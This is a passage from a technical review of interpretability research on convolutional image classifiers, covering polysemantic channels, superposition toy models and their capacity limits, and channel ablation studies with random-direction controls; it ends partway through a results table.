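In raw values, the maze seen from above is 11.3 units from the dog and 20 units from the other maze, so a clustering program might group it with the dog. The two mazes' contributions, however, are identical.

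Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They cropped each image to the part relevant to the channel and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. A good split has similar crops within each group and dissimilar crops in different groups. By this measure, PURE did better than an earlier method that groups images by the activations of the channel's own layer, and almost as well as grouping the crops directly by appearance with DINOv2, another large image model. The same trends held in all three networks, and with three, four or five groups instead of two.

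The gain depends on how CLIP measures similarity, and Dreyer and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgement to future work. The clustering also returns as many groups as the user requests, so PURE will split a channel even if it has only one meaning. Separate circuits don't prove separate meanings either. GoogLeNet's dog-head channel has different inputs for heads facing left and right, and PURE would probably split it by direction. Even when PURE works perfectly, only a channel together with the circuit driving it has a single meaning, and nobody can identify the circuit from the channel's value alone.

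Hesse and colleagues turn such a split into real channels. They make two copies of a polysemantic channel and delete from each the connections that mainly serve the other feature. The connections that serve neither feature in particular now count twice, so an additional channel carries only those, and the network subtracts it. If $A$ is the original channel's total input, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the parts specific to each feature, the result is

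$$(A - S_2) + (A - S_1) - (A - S_1 - S_2) = A$$

The network's output is therefore unchanged. The two copies averaged 114 and 125 per cent of the original channel's activation on images of their own feature, and −21 and −9 per cent on images of the other feature.

### How common polysemantic channels are

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives the most direct count. Of 50 channels inspected in CLIP's last convolutional layer, 76 per cent were judged interpretable, 18 per cent polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6 per cent not yet interpretable. The 18 per cent is only nine channels, so the true polysemantic share could plausibly be between about 7 and 29 per cent. CLIP learned from captions, and a network trained to classify objects might have a different share.

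The evidence for AlexNet is only indirect. Bau and colleagues' raters agreed on descriptions for a larger share of units in conv5 than in conv2, but a unit with an agreed description may also respond to something else, and one that is hard to describe may still respond to only one thing.

Studies of ResNet-50 have more often scored channels than counted how many respond to several things. Dreyer and colleagues place channels on a continuous scale, and Hesse and colleagues average their results over all the channels below their cut-off without reporting how many there are. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) compares the network's last two stages. It uses CLIP to group the 50 image patches that activate a channel most, then multiplies three scores: how well separated the groups are, how closely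 they follow the photographs' class labels, and how clearly each group matches one phrase better than any other. The median channel in the last stage scored higher than three-quarters of the channels in the stage before.

Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth, but their index doesn't require the groups to be unrelated. A channel that responds to dogs could score highly if its top patches divide neatly by breed. The trend might therefore reflect multifaceted channels, which Nguyen and colleagues also found to be more varied in deeper layers. The index is also unstable. Its ranking with 40 patches correlated at only 0.42 with the original ranking, which used 50. Judgments of which channels had clearly nameable groups correlated at only 0.21 between two versions of CLIP's text model.

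The separation score has a more basic problem. Gupta and Kumar calibrate it against randomly rotated copies of the same data, but rotation preserves every distance, so the groups in the copies should be as well separated as those in the original.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses a measure that does depend on how different the groups are. It divides a channel's example images into two groups and compares the overall direction of each in the activation space of a separate image model. The measure rates a channel as more polysemantic the further these directions diverge. In a user study, it outperformed an alternative based on how much more consistent the images become after the split.

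### Polysemantic channels and random directions

*Feature Visualization* treats unit 55 as a sign that single units may be the wrong basis for understanding a network. But it also reports that random directions seem interpretable less often than channels, and Goh and colleagues had the same impression of CLIP. Neither article gives figures for this comparison, although Network Dissection's rotation test supports the same conclusion.

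A channel with two meanings can be much easier to describe than a random direction. Suppose a layer represents 256 independent features that vary equally, and one channel combines cats and cars in equal parts. That channel has a correlation of 0.71 with each, whereas a random direction typically has a correlation of about 0.06 with any one feature. Someone who knows both meanings can use the channel to narrow down what is in the image, then check other channels to decide between a cat and a car.

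## Superposition: representing more features than there are channels

A channel may respond to both cats and cars because its layer has more features to represent than channels. This is hard to check in a trained image classifier, because nobody has a complete list of its features. Elhage and colleagues therefore built networks small enough to inspect completely, and supplied the features themselves.

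### Squeezing many features into few dimensions

The input to their basic network is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When $S$ is high, the features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs, much as dog heads are absent from most parts of most photographs. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

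$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column $W_i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the smaller space. Multiplying $h$ by $W^\top$ takes a reading along every one of these directions. The network then adds a learned constant to each reading, and the ReLU removes the negative results. Training reduces the error

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

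where the importance $I_i$ sets how much a mistake about feature $i$ costs. In a network that has to tell dog breeds apart, for example, floppy ears would have high importance.

Without the ReLU, the best the network can do is to store the $m$ most important features along perpendicular directions and ignore the rest, however sparse they are. The reason is visible in an approximate form of the loss for this linear version:

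$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second grows when their directions overlap, and in a linear network this increase is always at least as large as the drop in the first sum from representing an extra feature. The ReLU changes this by removing some of the interference. If only one feature is active, the ReLU sets any negative reading for another feature to zero, so that reading adds no error. A slightly negative constant $b$ lets the ReLU remove small positive readings too.

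Elhage and colleagues trained networks to fit five features of different importance into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks with 20 features and five dimensions also stored more features as each was absent more often, and the most important features kept their own dimensions longest.

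The change from one arrangement to another was abrupt. With two features and one dimension, for instance, the network can ignore either feature or store both in opposite directions, and the best choice jumps between these options as sparsity or importance varies.

### Three features at 120 degrees

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to represent wheels, fur and mud, this time along three evenly spaced directions:

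$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac{1}{2} & -\tfrac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

Any two of these directions have a product of −½. With $b$ set to zero, the network reads three inputs as follows.

| Active features | Stored vector | Readings for wheel, fur, mud | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| Wheel 0.8, fur 0.6 | (0.5, 0.52) | 0.5, 0.2, −0.7 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
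| All three 0.8 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single feature exactly, at any strength. With two features, it identifies the right ones but underestimates both. A better decoder could recover the true values of 0.8 and 0.6, because each point in the plane corresponds to only one combination of at most two features. In the last case, three equally strong features produce the same vector as an empty image, so no decoder can distinguish the two. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such collisions by assigning red, green and blue to the three directions, which gives a dark red and a salmon pink identical coordinates.

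How often the features occur together determines whether this arrangement is worth its errors. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, is active with probability $p$ independently of the others, and matters equally. The triangle's expected squared error is $1.5p^2(1+p)$. Storing two features perfectly and always guessing the average for the third gives an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$.

| Chance that a feature is active | Error with two features stored | Error with the triangle |
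|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

The triangle has the smaller error whenever each feature is active less than a third of the time. When each is active 1% of the time, its error is about 65 times smaller.

Representing more features than channels in this way requires the ReLU at the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* analyzes two equally common features stored in opposite directions along one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all of the variation in both, but the best linear decoder never recovers more than half. A poor result from a linear test therefore doesn't prove that a feature is missing from a layer.

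So far, however, no axis in the compressed space is special. Applying any rotation $Q$ to $h$ replaces $W$ with $QW$, and since $(QW)^\top(QW) = W^\top W$, the output stays the same.

### Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer

The version closest to a convolutional layer applies a ReLU to the compressed values as well:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The hidden layer now has a privileged basis in the architectural sense. Elhage and colleagues gave this network ten features and five hidden units and varied how often the features were active. For each setting shown, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

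| How often each feature is active | Units with one feature | Units with several | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5–8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

When features are common, the hidden ReLU leads each unit to represent one feature, as the incentive argument predicts. When they are somewhat rarer, the three most important features keep their own units, while the next three share two units in a binary code. One of these three features activates the first unit, another activates the second, and the last activates both. At the bottom of the table, each feature corresponds to a different pair of units, and five units form exactly ten pairs.

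The network has the same ReLU and the same number of units in every row, so its axes are equally privileged, and only the data differ. An architecture that privileges the axes therefore can't guarantee that each unit has one meaning, even in a network where it demonstrably encourages this.

Later layers can still use such a code. Black and colleagues give the example of one unit that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later unit can detect a car from the two together if its threshold is too high for either to reach alone.

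In a wide layer, a code of this kind could also pass Network Dissection's rotation test. This is because features spread over two channels match single channels better than they match random axes, as do the four-channel mixtures described earlier.

Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness in this toy network. The network only has to copy its input, so the hidden ReLU is just an obstacle. If the hidden units have an adjustable constant, training makes it large enough to keep their values positive, so the ReLU does nothing.

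They therefore designed a task that needs the ReLU. Features could now be negative, and the network had to output the absolute value of each one. One way to compute it uses two hidden units per feature:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

With 40 hidden units, this method covers only 20 features. The experiment used 100, of steadily decreasing importance. When each feature was active at least 30 per cent of the time, every unit represented one feature. At 10 per cent, a few units began to represent more than one. At 3 per cent, a small number of units each represented many of the less important features, and at 0.1 per cent every unit was highly polysemantic. In the middle of this range, some units represented one feature and others represented many, and the most important features tended to have units of their own.

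Many units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several more. Their strongest activations would nearly all come from the main feature, so someone looking only at the top examples would probably miss the others.

The network also learned a way to limit the damage from sharing. In a simplified version, a unit receives feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½, and the output layer multiplies the unit's value by ½ for A and by 2 for B. If A is 1 and B is 0, the unit's value is 2, so the output for A is correctly 1, but the output for B is 4 instead of 0. If A is 0 and B is −1, the unit's value is ½, so the output for B is correctly 1, and the output for A is 0.25 instead of 0. Nearly all the interference therefore affects B's output, which a second unit suppresses whenever A is active.

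The sparsity of the data alone doesn't determine how many units end up with a single meaning. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that initializing the units with negative biases produced more units with a single meaning. This did not increase the loss on the feature-decoding task it studied, even when the network had fewer units than features.

### How many features can a layer hold?

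A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ perpendicular directions. If directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, there can be far more of them. Two random directions in $m$ dimensions have a cosine similarity of around $1/\sqrt{m}$, positive or negative, and the probability that its size exceeds some tolerance $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among $N$ random directions there are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds the tolerance is below $N^2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. This is less than one as long as

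$$N \leq e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}$$

which means that a set of $N$ nearly perpendicular directions must exist.

The number grows exponentially with $m$, but it also depends heavily on the tolerance. With 256 channels and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula guarantees almost nine million directions. With a tolerance of 0.2, it guarantees only 13, which is useless because 256 channels already allow 256 perpendicular directions. With 2,048 channels, the width of ResNet-50's last stage, it guarantees nearly 800 million at the same tolerance.

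Small overlaps also add up. For $n$ unit-length directions in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps between one direction and all the others sum to at least $(n-m)/m$ on average. With 1,024 features in 256 channels, that sum is 3. If ten other features are active at full strength, and the overlaps are as small as possible and random in sign, they change a feature's reading by about 0.17. If 100 are active, the change is about 0.54, more than half the feature's own full strength.

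The number of features that can be active at once is therefore more tightly limited than the number of available directions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved this for the toy decoder with features that are either on or off. If the active features are random, the decoder can usually identify up to order $m/\log n$ of them. If it has to succeed for every combination, the limit is of order $\sqrt{m}$, even when the directions are spread out as evenly as possible. In that case, quadrupling the channels would only double the number of features that could be active at once.

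Exponential growth disappears altogether if each feature occurs with a fixed frequency, because adding features to the layer also adds active ones. Using a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, Elhage and colleagues conclude that $m$ must grow at least in proportion to

$$-n(1-S)\log(1-S)$$

For a given $S$, the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Ignoring an unknown constant, the limit is about 22 features per dimension if each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, and about 145 if each is active 0.1 per cent of the time.

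#### Computing is harder than storing

A layer in a real network also has to compute new features from old ones. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied tasks in which a network is given a list of feature pairs and has to report whether both features in each pair are present. A vision network might do something similar when it combines a wheel and a window into evidence for a car.

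Adler and Shavit proved that $m$ units can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ such outputs. Their proof counts the possible tasks. A network that can be set up to handle any list of $K$ pairs needs different weights for each list, and specifying the list takes on the order of $K \log K$ bits. Layers of $m$ units have about $m^2$ weights between them, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, $m^2$ must be at least of order $K \log K$. The argument works for any activation function, and a version of it holds even if the network makes some errors. They also constructed a network that comes close to the limit if few input features are active at once.

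For 256 units, $m^2/\log_2 m$ is 8,192, or 32 outputs per unit, again ignoring the constant. The theorem therefore allows many polysemantic channels, but it rules out the exponential numbers of features that storage alone would permit. It applies to a design that must handle every task in a large family, so a network that performs only one very regular task might need fewer units.

The absolute-value experiment is weaker evidence of computation on superposed features than it might seem. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that the hidden layer was smaller than the input, which makes it hard to tell whether the network computes on superposed features or fits the calculation into few units in some other way.

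### Other causes of polysemantic channels

Superposition makes some polysemantic channels unavoidable, but they can also arise without it, as in the earlier example of channels p and q. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) likewise treats overlapping feature directions as only one of several causes of polysemanticity. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* criticizes many researchers and grantmakers for treating the two ideas as the same.

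#### Chance at the start of training

A network might also combine features by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte et al. showed with theory and experiments that this can happen even when the network has enough units for each feature to have its own.

Their toy network resembles the basic model of superposition, with an added penalty on the total size of the encoding weights. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its current size, while the penalty subtracts a fixed amount, so large weights grow and small ones shrink to zero. Each feature tends to end up on the unit that had the largest weight for it at the start. The penalty thus privileges the unit axes and drives every feature onto one of them, but two features can still share an axis.

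With $n$ features and $m$ units, there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, and each pair has probability $1/m$ of starting out strongest on the same unit. In half of these collisions the two weights have opposite signs, so the output ReLU can keep the features apart and training does not push them onto different units. The expected number of units shared by accident is therefore about $n^2/4m$. For 256 features, this gives 64 shared units out of 256, or four out of 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed with the formula.

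In those experiments, however, no input contained two features at once. If two features sometimes occur together, sharing a unit causes errors, which training can reduce by giving the features separate units. The effect may therefore be weaker in photographs, although many pairs of visual features seldom appear in the same place.

#### Related features and strong activations

Features can also share dimensions because they are related. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes features that share dimensions only because they rarely occur together from features whose arrangement reflects real structure, such as the days of the week, which form a cycle. The angles of edges in an image also form a cycle, and giving each angle a separate direction would lose the information about which angles are close to each other.

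Black and colleagues question whether a direction has a fixed meaning. They scaled up the activations that images produced in a hidden layer of GoogLeNet. Scaling preserves an activation's direction but can switch later ReLUs on or off, and it sometimes changed the network's answer, for instance from cougar to cheetah. They propose describing the network by regions of activation space in which the same later units are on. They found that clusters of neighbouring activations mostly had a single meaning, but also that some directions kept largely the same meaning across many regions, and they are unsure whether regions are worth the extra complexity.

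#### How to tell the causes apart

The accounts make different predictions, some of which experiments could check.

| Cause of shared channels | If the layer gets more channels | If training starts from different weights | If training forces the features apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| More features than channels | Sharing falls as the number of channels nears the number of features | Groupings partly follow which features occur together | The network loses features or accuracy |
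| Features that fit, but lie off the axes | No necessary change | Different mixtures are possible | The layer loses no information |
| Chance at the start | Sharing falls, but some remains even with spare channels | Groupings change at random | Little or no loss |
| Related features | Sharing can continue | Similar groupings recur | The relationship becomes harder to read |

The groupings are of limited use as a test because they can reflect which features occur together in the training data. In toy models with correlated features, Elhage and colleagues found that features that occur together tend to take perpendicular directions, while features that never occur together tend to take opposite ones. Two networks trained on the same photographs might therefore both combine cats with cars, because cats and cars seldom appear together. A polysemantic channel could then recur across networks and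 look like part of a convergent basis.

### What researchers have observed in vision networks

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in their review, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, that "ample evidence" suggests neural networks encode features in superposition. Their claim is about neural networks in general. For convolutional image classifiers, most of the evidence is indirect, since superposition would produce it but other causes might too.

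Elhage and colleagues list several such signs. Real layers often contain both polysemantic channels and channels with one clear meaning, as the absolute-value network did. They also report, without giving numbers, that the share of polysemantic channels in GoogLeNet (which they call InceptionV1) rises with depth. They attribute this to later layers representing rarer features, which are easier to superpose. A floppy ear, for example, occurs less often than an edge.

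The observation fits the theory, but nobody has measured how rarely the features involved occur. Later layers of GoogLeNet also have more channels, which should reduce crowding unless the number of useful features rises faster. The trend might partly reflect multifaceted channels, as might the index that Gupta and Kumar used for ResNet-50.

#### Discouraging superposition during training

In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent superposition and measured how accuracy changed. They took this approach because they consider it nearly impossible to observe superposition directly in networks trained on real photographs.

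Their tool was SoLU, an activation function that multiplies each channel's value by its share in a softmax over all the channels:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax gives the largest values most of the weight, so SoLU favours activity concentrated in a few channels. It turns (2, 0, 0, 0) into about (1.42, 0, 0, 0), but reduces (1, 1, 1, 1), a vector of the same length, to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Hollard and colleagues followed SoLU with layer normalisation and placed both at the end of each block, just before the residual connection. They trained networks with several kinds of block on CIFAR-10, keeping the overall design the same.

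| Type of block | Loss of accuracy with SoLU |
|---|---|
| Inverted bottleneck (MobileNetV2 and V3) | Nearly 50% |
| Inverted bottleneck with layer normalisation | 17% |
| ConvNeXt | About 1% |
| ConvNeXt with batch normalisation and ReLU | 6% on average |
| Sandglass (MobileNeXt) with layer normalisation | 4% |

Hollard and colleagues conclude that the MobileNet blocks depend on interference between features, whereas ConvNeXt largely avoids it. Their evidence is that some designs perform much worse with SoLU than others. But SoLU penalises any code that spreads a feature across channels, even one without superposition, such as two perpendicular features at 45 degrees to the axes. The layer normalisation also rescales the whole vector, so it can restore some of the activity that SoLU has weakened. And because the networks used SoLU from the start of training, ConvNeXt's small loss in performance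 shows that such a network can learn to work without spreading its features, but not that an ordinary ConvNeXt does so.

Hollard and colleagues also measured how far the maps of different channels overlapped. In MobileNetV3, the design they consider dependent on interference, most maps were close to perpendicular. After training with SoLU, the maps overlapped more. They take this as further evidence that the network relies on interference. But overlap between channels is different from overlap between features. It shows whether channels are active in the same places, and reveals little about how many features each one carries. The rotated channels p and q, for instance, both respond to wheels and fur, yet their maps would be perpendicular if the two features were equally common and never appeared together.

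#### Comparing networks after separating features

Longon and colleagues compared image classifiers with other networks and with brain recordings. Separating features with sparse autoencoders raised the similarity scores in both comparisons, even when the scores were computed with linear regression. Linear regression can undo a rotation by itself, so features that were merely rotated off the channel axes would not have lowered those scores. The improvement therefore points to something more than rotated axes.

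Superposition would explain why the regression scores higher after a sparse autoencoder separates the features, since a linear map can't fully separate features that overlap. *Measuring the Representational Alignment of Neural Systems in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about standard similarity measures, which work on raw activations. But the sparse autoencoder also applies an activation function and produces more values than the original layer had, and either change could improve the regression's predictions. Even if superposition is the cause, the higher score doesn't show how many features either network has.

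## Removing and combining channels to test what they do

A channel could respond to wheels without affecting how the network classifies anything that has wheels. Researchers test for an effect by ablation, which means switching the channel off, leaving the rest of the network alone and measuring how much worse the network performs. Ablation is relevant to the condition Freiesleben found missing from Network Dissection, which is that changing a channel should change the concept's role in the network's predictions.

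Ablating a channel removes one direction from activation space. The same can be done to any direction $d$, by subtracting the part of the activation vector $a$ that lies along it:

$$a' = a - (d \cdot a)\,d$$

If $d$ is a channel axis, this sets the channel to zero. In the wheel and fur example, removing the wheel channel turns a tyre's (10, 0) into (0, 0), the same as an empty road, and leaves a dog's back at (0, 10). Removing the rotated axis p turns the tyre into (5, −5) and the dog's back into (−5, 5). Later layers could still tell those two apart, but a dog lying against a tyre would look like an empty road. An ablation study can show that the channel axes are special only if it also removes other directions, such as random ones, for comparison.

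### Are selective channels more important?

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network depends most on the channels that respond mainly to one class. They used a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they ablated a channel by setting its whole map to zero. On CIFAR-10, this did less damage than fixing the map at its average value.

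For each channel, they averaged the map over all positions and then over all test images of each class. The class-selectivity index compares the class with the highest average, $\mu_{max}$, with the mean over all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

The table gives the index for some imaginary channels in a network with ten classes, assuming each channel does not activate for the classes not mentioned.

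| Channel | Selectivity |
|---|---|
| Active for cars only | 1 |
| Equally active for cars and lorries | 0.8 |
| Equally active for cars and cats | 0.8 |
| Equally active for five classes | 0.38 |
| Equally active for all ten classes | 0 |

The second channel might be a wheel detector and the third is probably polysemantic, but they have the same score. When there are many classes, a channel can also score high while responding to several of them. With 1,000 classes, a channel equally active for ten and inactive for the rest would score 0.98.

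Selective channels were no more important than others. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the loss caused by ablating it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective channels tended to do less harm. Nearly all of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Selective channels in the ImageNet network were no more important either. Replacing the selectivity index with mutual information, which also counts a channel's ability to distinguish several classes, gave similar results.

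Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, and that the result might not hold for selectivity for features.

They did not ablate random directions. Their only test away from the channel axes added random noise to all the units at once, and it compared different networks rather than comparing channels with other directions. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels were more sensitive than ordinary ones to both the noise and the loss of channels, so their fragility is not specific to the channel axes.

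### Damage to particular classes

Average accuracy across all classes can hide a large effect on a few of them. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ablated channels one at a time in AlexNet and ResNet18 and recorded the change in accuracy for each class.

One channel in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places365 responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Because there are 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although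 removing any single channel lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

Removing a more selective channel reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. A simple classifier, given the concepts that a channel matched, correctly predicted which of the 365 classes would be worst affected for 39 per cent of channels in networks that the classifier had not been trained on.

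Picking the worst-affected class after the ablation somewhat exaggerates the damage. Suppose ablating a channel changes whether the network is right on 4 per cent of images, with gains and losses equally likely. The accuracy on a class with 200 test images would then typically rise or fall by about 1.4 percentage points by chance, and the worst-affected of 365 classes would lose about 4. Losses of 23 or 50 points are far larger than this, but some of the smaller losses may be partly noise.

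#### The random-direction control

Zhou and colleagues ran the control in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and in the last stage of ResNet18. They randomly rotated the layer's activations, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back, repeating this for each coordinate and again recording the worst-affected class each time. Picking the worst class inflates the measured effect equally for random directions, so the comparison also accounts for chance.

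Ablating channels hurt performance on individual classes more than ablating random directions did. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that it was visible only on a graph with a greatly enlarged scale.

This is direct evidence that the channel axes matter to what the network does, not only to how people label it. But random directions are a weak baseline, as they were in Network Dissection's rotation test. If a layer with 256 channels represented wheels as an equal mixture of four of them, ablating any one of the four would lower the reading along the wheel direction from 10 to 7.5, while removing a random direction would typically lower it only to about 9.96.

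How much class information is concentrated in single channels also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout on the last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of its channels in each training batch. Removing any one channel from the trained network then did much less damage to the class it affected most, and far fewer of the layer's channels matched a concept. Accuracy was only 2 per cent lower, so the network could do nearly as well with the information spread out. Single channels in the layer below, however, became more important.

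### Ablating groups of channels

A class may depend on several channels at once. In the AlexNet experiments, ablating the five channels that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and ablating ten lowered it by more than 40. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen channels made almost no difference.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did a similar experiment on the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They used training images to rank the channels by how much ablating each one reduced the network's ability to tell a given class from all the others, then tested the ranking on new images. For ski resorts, the top four channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and ablating all four lowered accuracy from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent.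 The table shows the results for larger groups.

| Channels removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance is 50%) | All 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes followed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's top 20 channels left accuracy at 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

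These figures show that each class depends mainly on a small group of channels, but not that channels are the right units to group, because the main experiments don't compare them with other axes. A fair control would rotate the layer, rank the 512 random axes in the same way and remove the 20 that matter most to the class. Some random axes would matter more to classifying ski resorts than others, so removing the top 20 would do more harm than removing 20 at random.

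Bau and colleagues also studied a generative network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures of churches. Its channels help draw objects instead of detecting them. They chose the 20 channels in one layer whose activity best matched the trees in the finished pictures. Setting those channels to zero removed 53.3 per cent of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them.

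Forcing 20 door channels to a high value added doors to walls, and worked especially well over windows, but hardly ever added them in the sky or on trees. The effect of the door channels therefore depends on the other channels' values, and a label such as "door" leaves out this dependence. Removing the tree channels left nearly half of the tree pixels in place, so other channels must help to draw trees. This experiment had no random-direction control either.

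### How far the studies disagree

Morcos and colleagues measured the effect on all classes together, whereas the other two studies measured it one class at a time. Zhou and colleagues reproduced Morcos and colleagues' finding when they also measured all classes together, so the data hardly conflict.

The studies also define a meaningful channel differently. A tree detector helps to recognise ski resorts, parks and forest paths, so it has low class selectivity even if it responds only to trees. Bau and colleagues found that the channels important to the most classes also matched concepts best. A network could therefore rely heavily on channels with clear meanings without relying on class-selective ones.

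Batch normalisation may explain some of the remaining difference. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks by default, and found that it makes channels less selective. Zhou and colleagues' main AlexNet did not have it, and adding it reduced the damage to individual classes.

Ablation can show only so much in any of these studies. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that different units partly duplicate one another, so a channel that carries a feature may still seem unimportant when it is removed alone. Results also depend on timing, since ablating selective units does more harm early in training than later, according to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that ablation tests whether a trained network uses its selective units, and that testing whether it had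 to learn them requires changing the training.

### Random channels are not random directions

Ablation studies from 2025 and 2026 often include a random control, but this is usually a set of random channels. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tests methods that produce heatmaps of the pixels behind a prediction. In VGG16 and ResNet50, ablating channels chosen because they supported the prediction cut the score of one such method, Grad-CAM, to about 40% of its original value. Ablating the same number of random channels left the scores of all the methods at about 99.5% of their original values on average.

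*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports a smaller effect. It ranks channels by how strongly each is tied to a marked region of the picture. Removing 40 per cent of the channels left the network's confidence that a cat was a Birman at 0.84 when the most strongly tied channels went first, 0.90 when the order was random and 0.94 when the least strongly tied went first. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026), zeroing 140 selected channels reduced a measure of an illusion's effect by 43.8 per cent, compared with an average of 4.7 per cent for 500 random sets of the same size.

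These controls show that the chosen channels differ from other channels, but they can't show whether channels differ from other directions, because they only compare sets of channels.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each ResNet-50 channel contributed to the network's top answer for each image, then trained a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. For the black widow spider, they ablated the 2 per cent of channels with the most weight in the two groups that best matched the class. This greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left others largely unaffected. Fewer channels had to be ablated to abolish recognition of a class when they were chosen using groups based on contributions rather than activations. So how active a channel is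 can be a poor guide to what it does, but here too the interventions were all on whole channels.

The closest recent counterpart to the 2018 control is in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, which pushes activations along a direction instead of removing it. A direction scores near 1 for a class if the push consistently raises the network's probability for that class, near −1 if it consistently lowers it, and near 0 if the effect is inconsistent. A significance test compares each direction with random ones. The table gives the average absolute score for the last convolutional layer of five networks. Each set has as many directions as the layer has channels.

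| Network | Channel axes | Principal components | Learned directions (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.61, 0.63 |
| EfficientNet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94, 0.94 |
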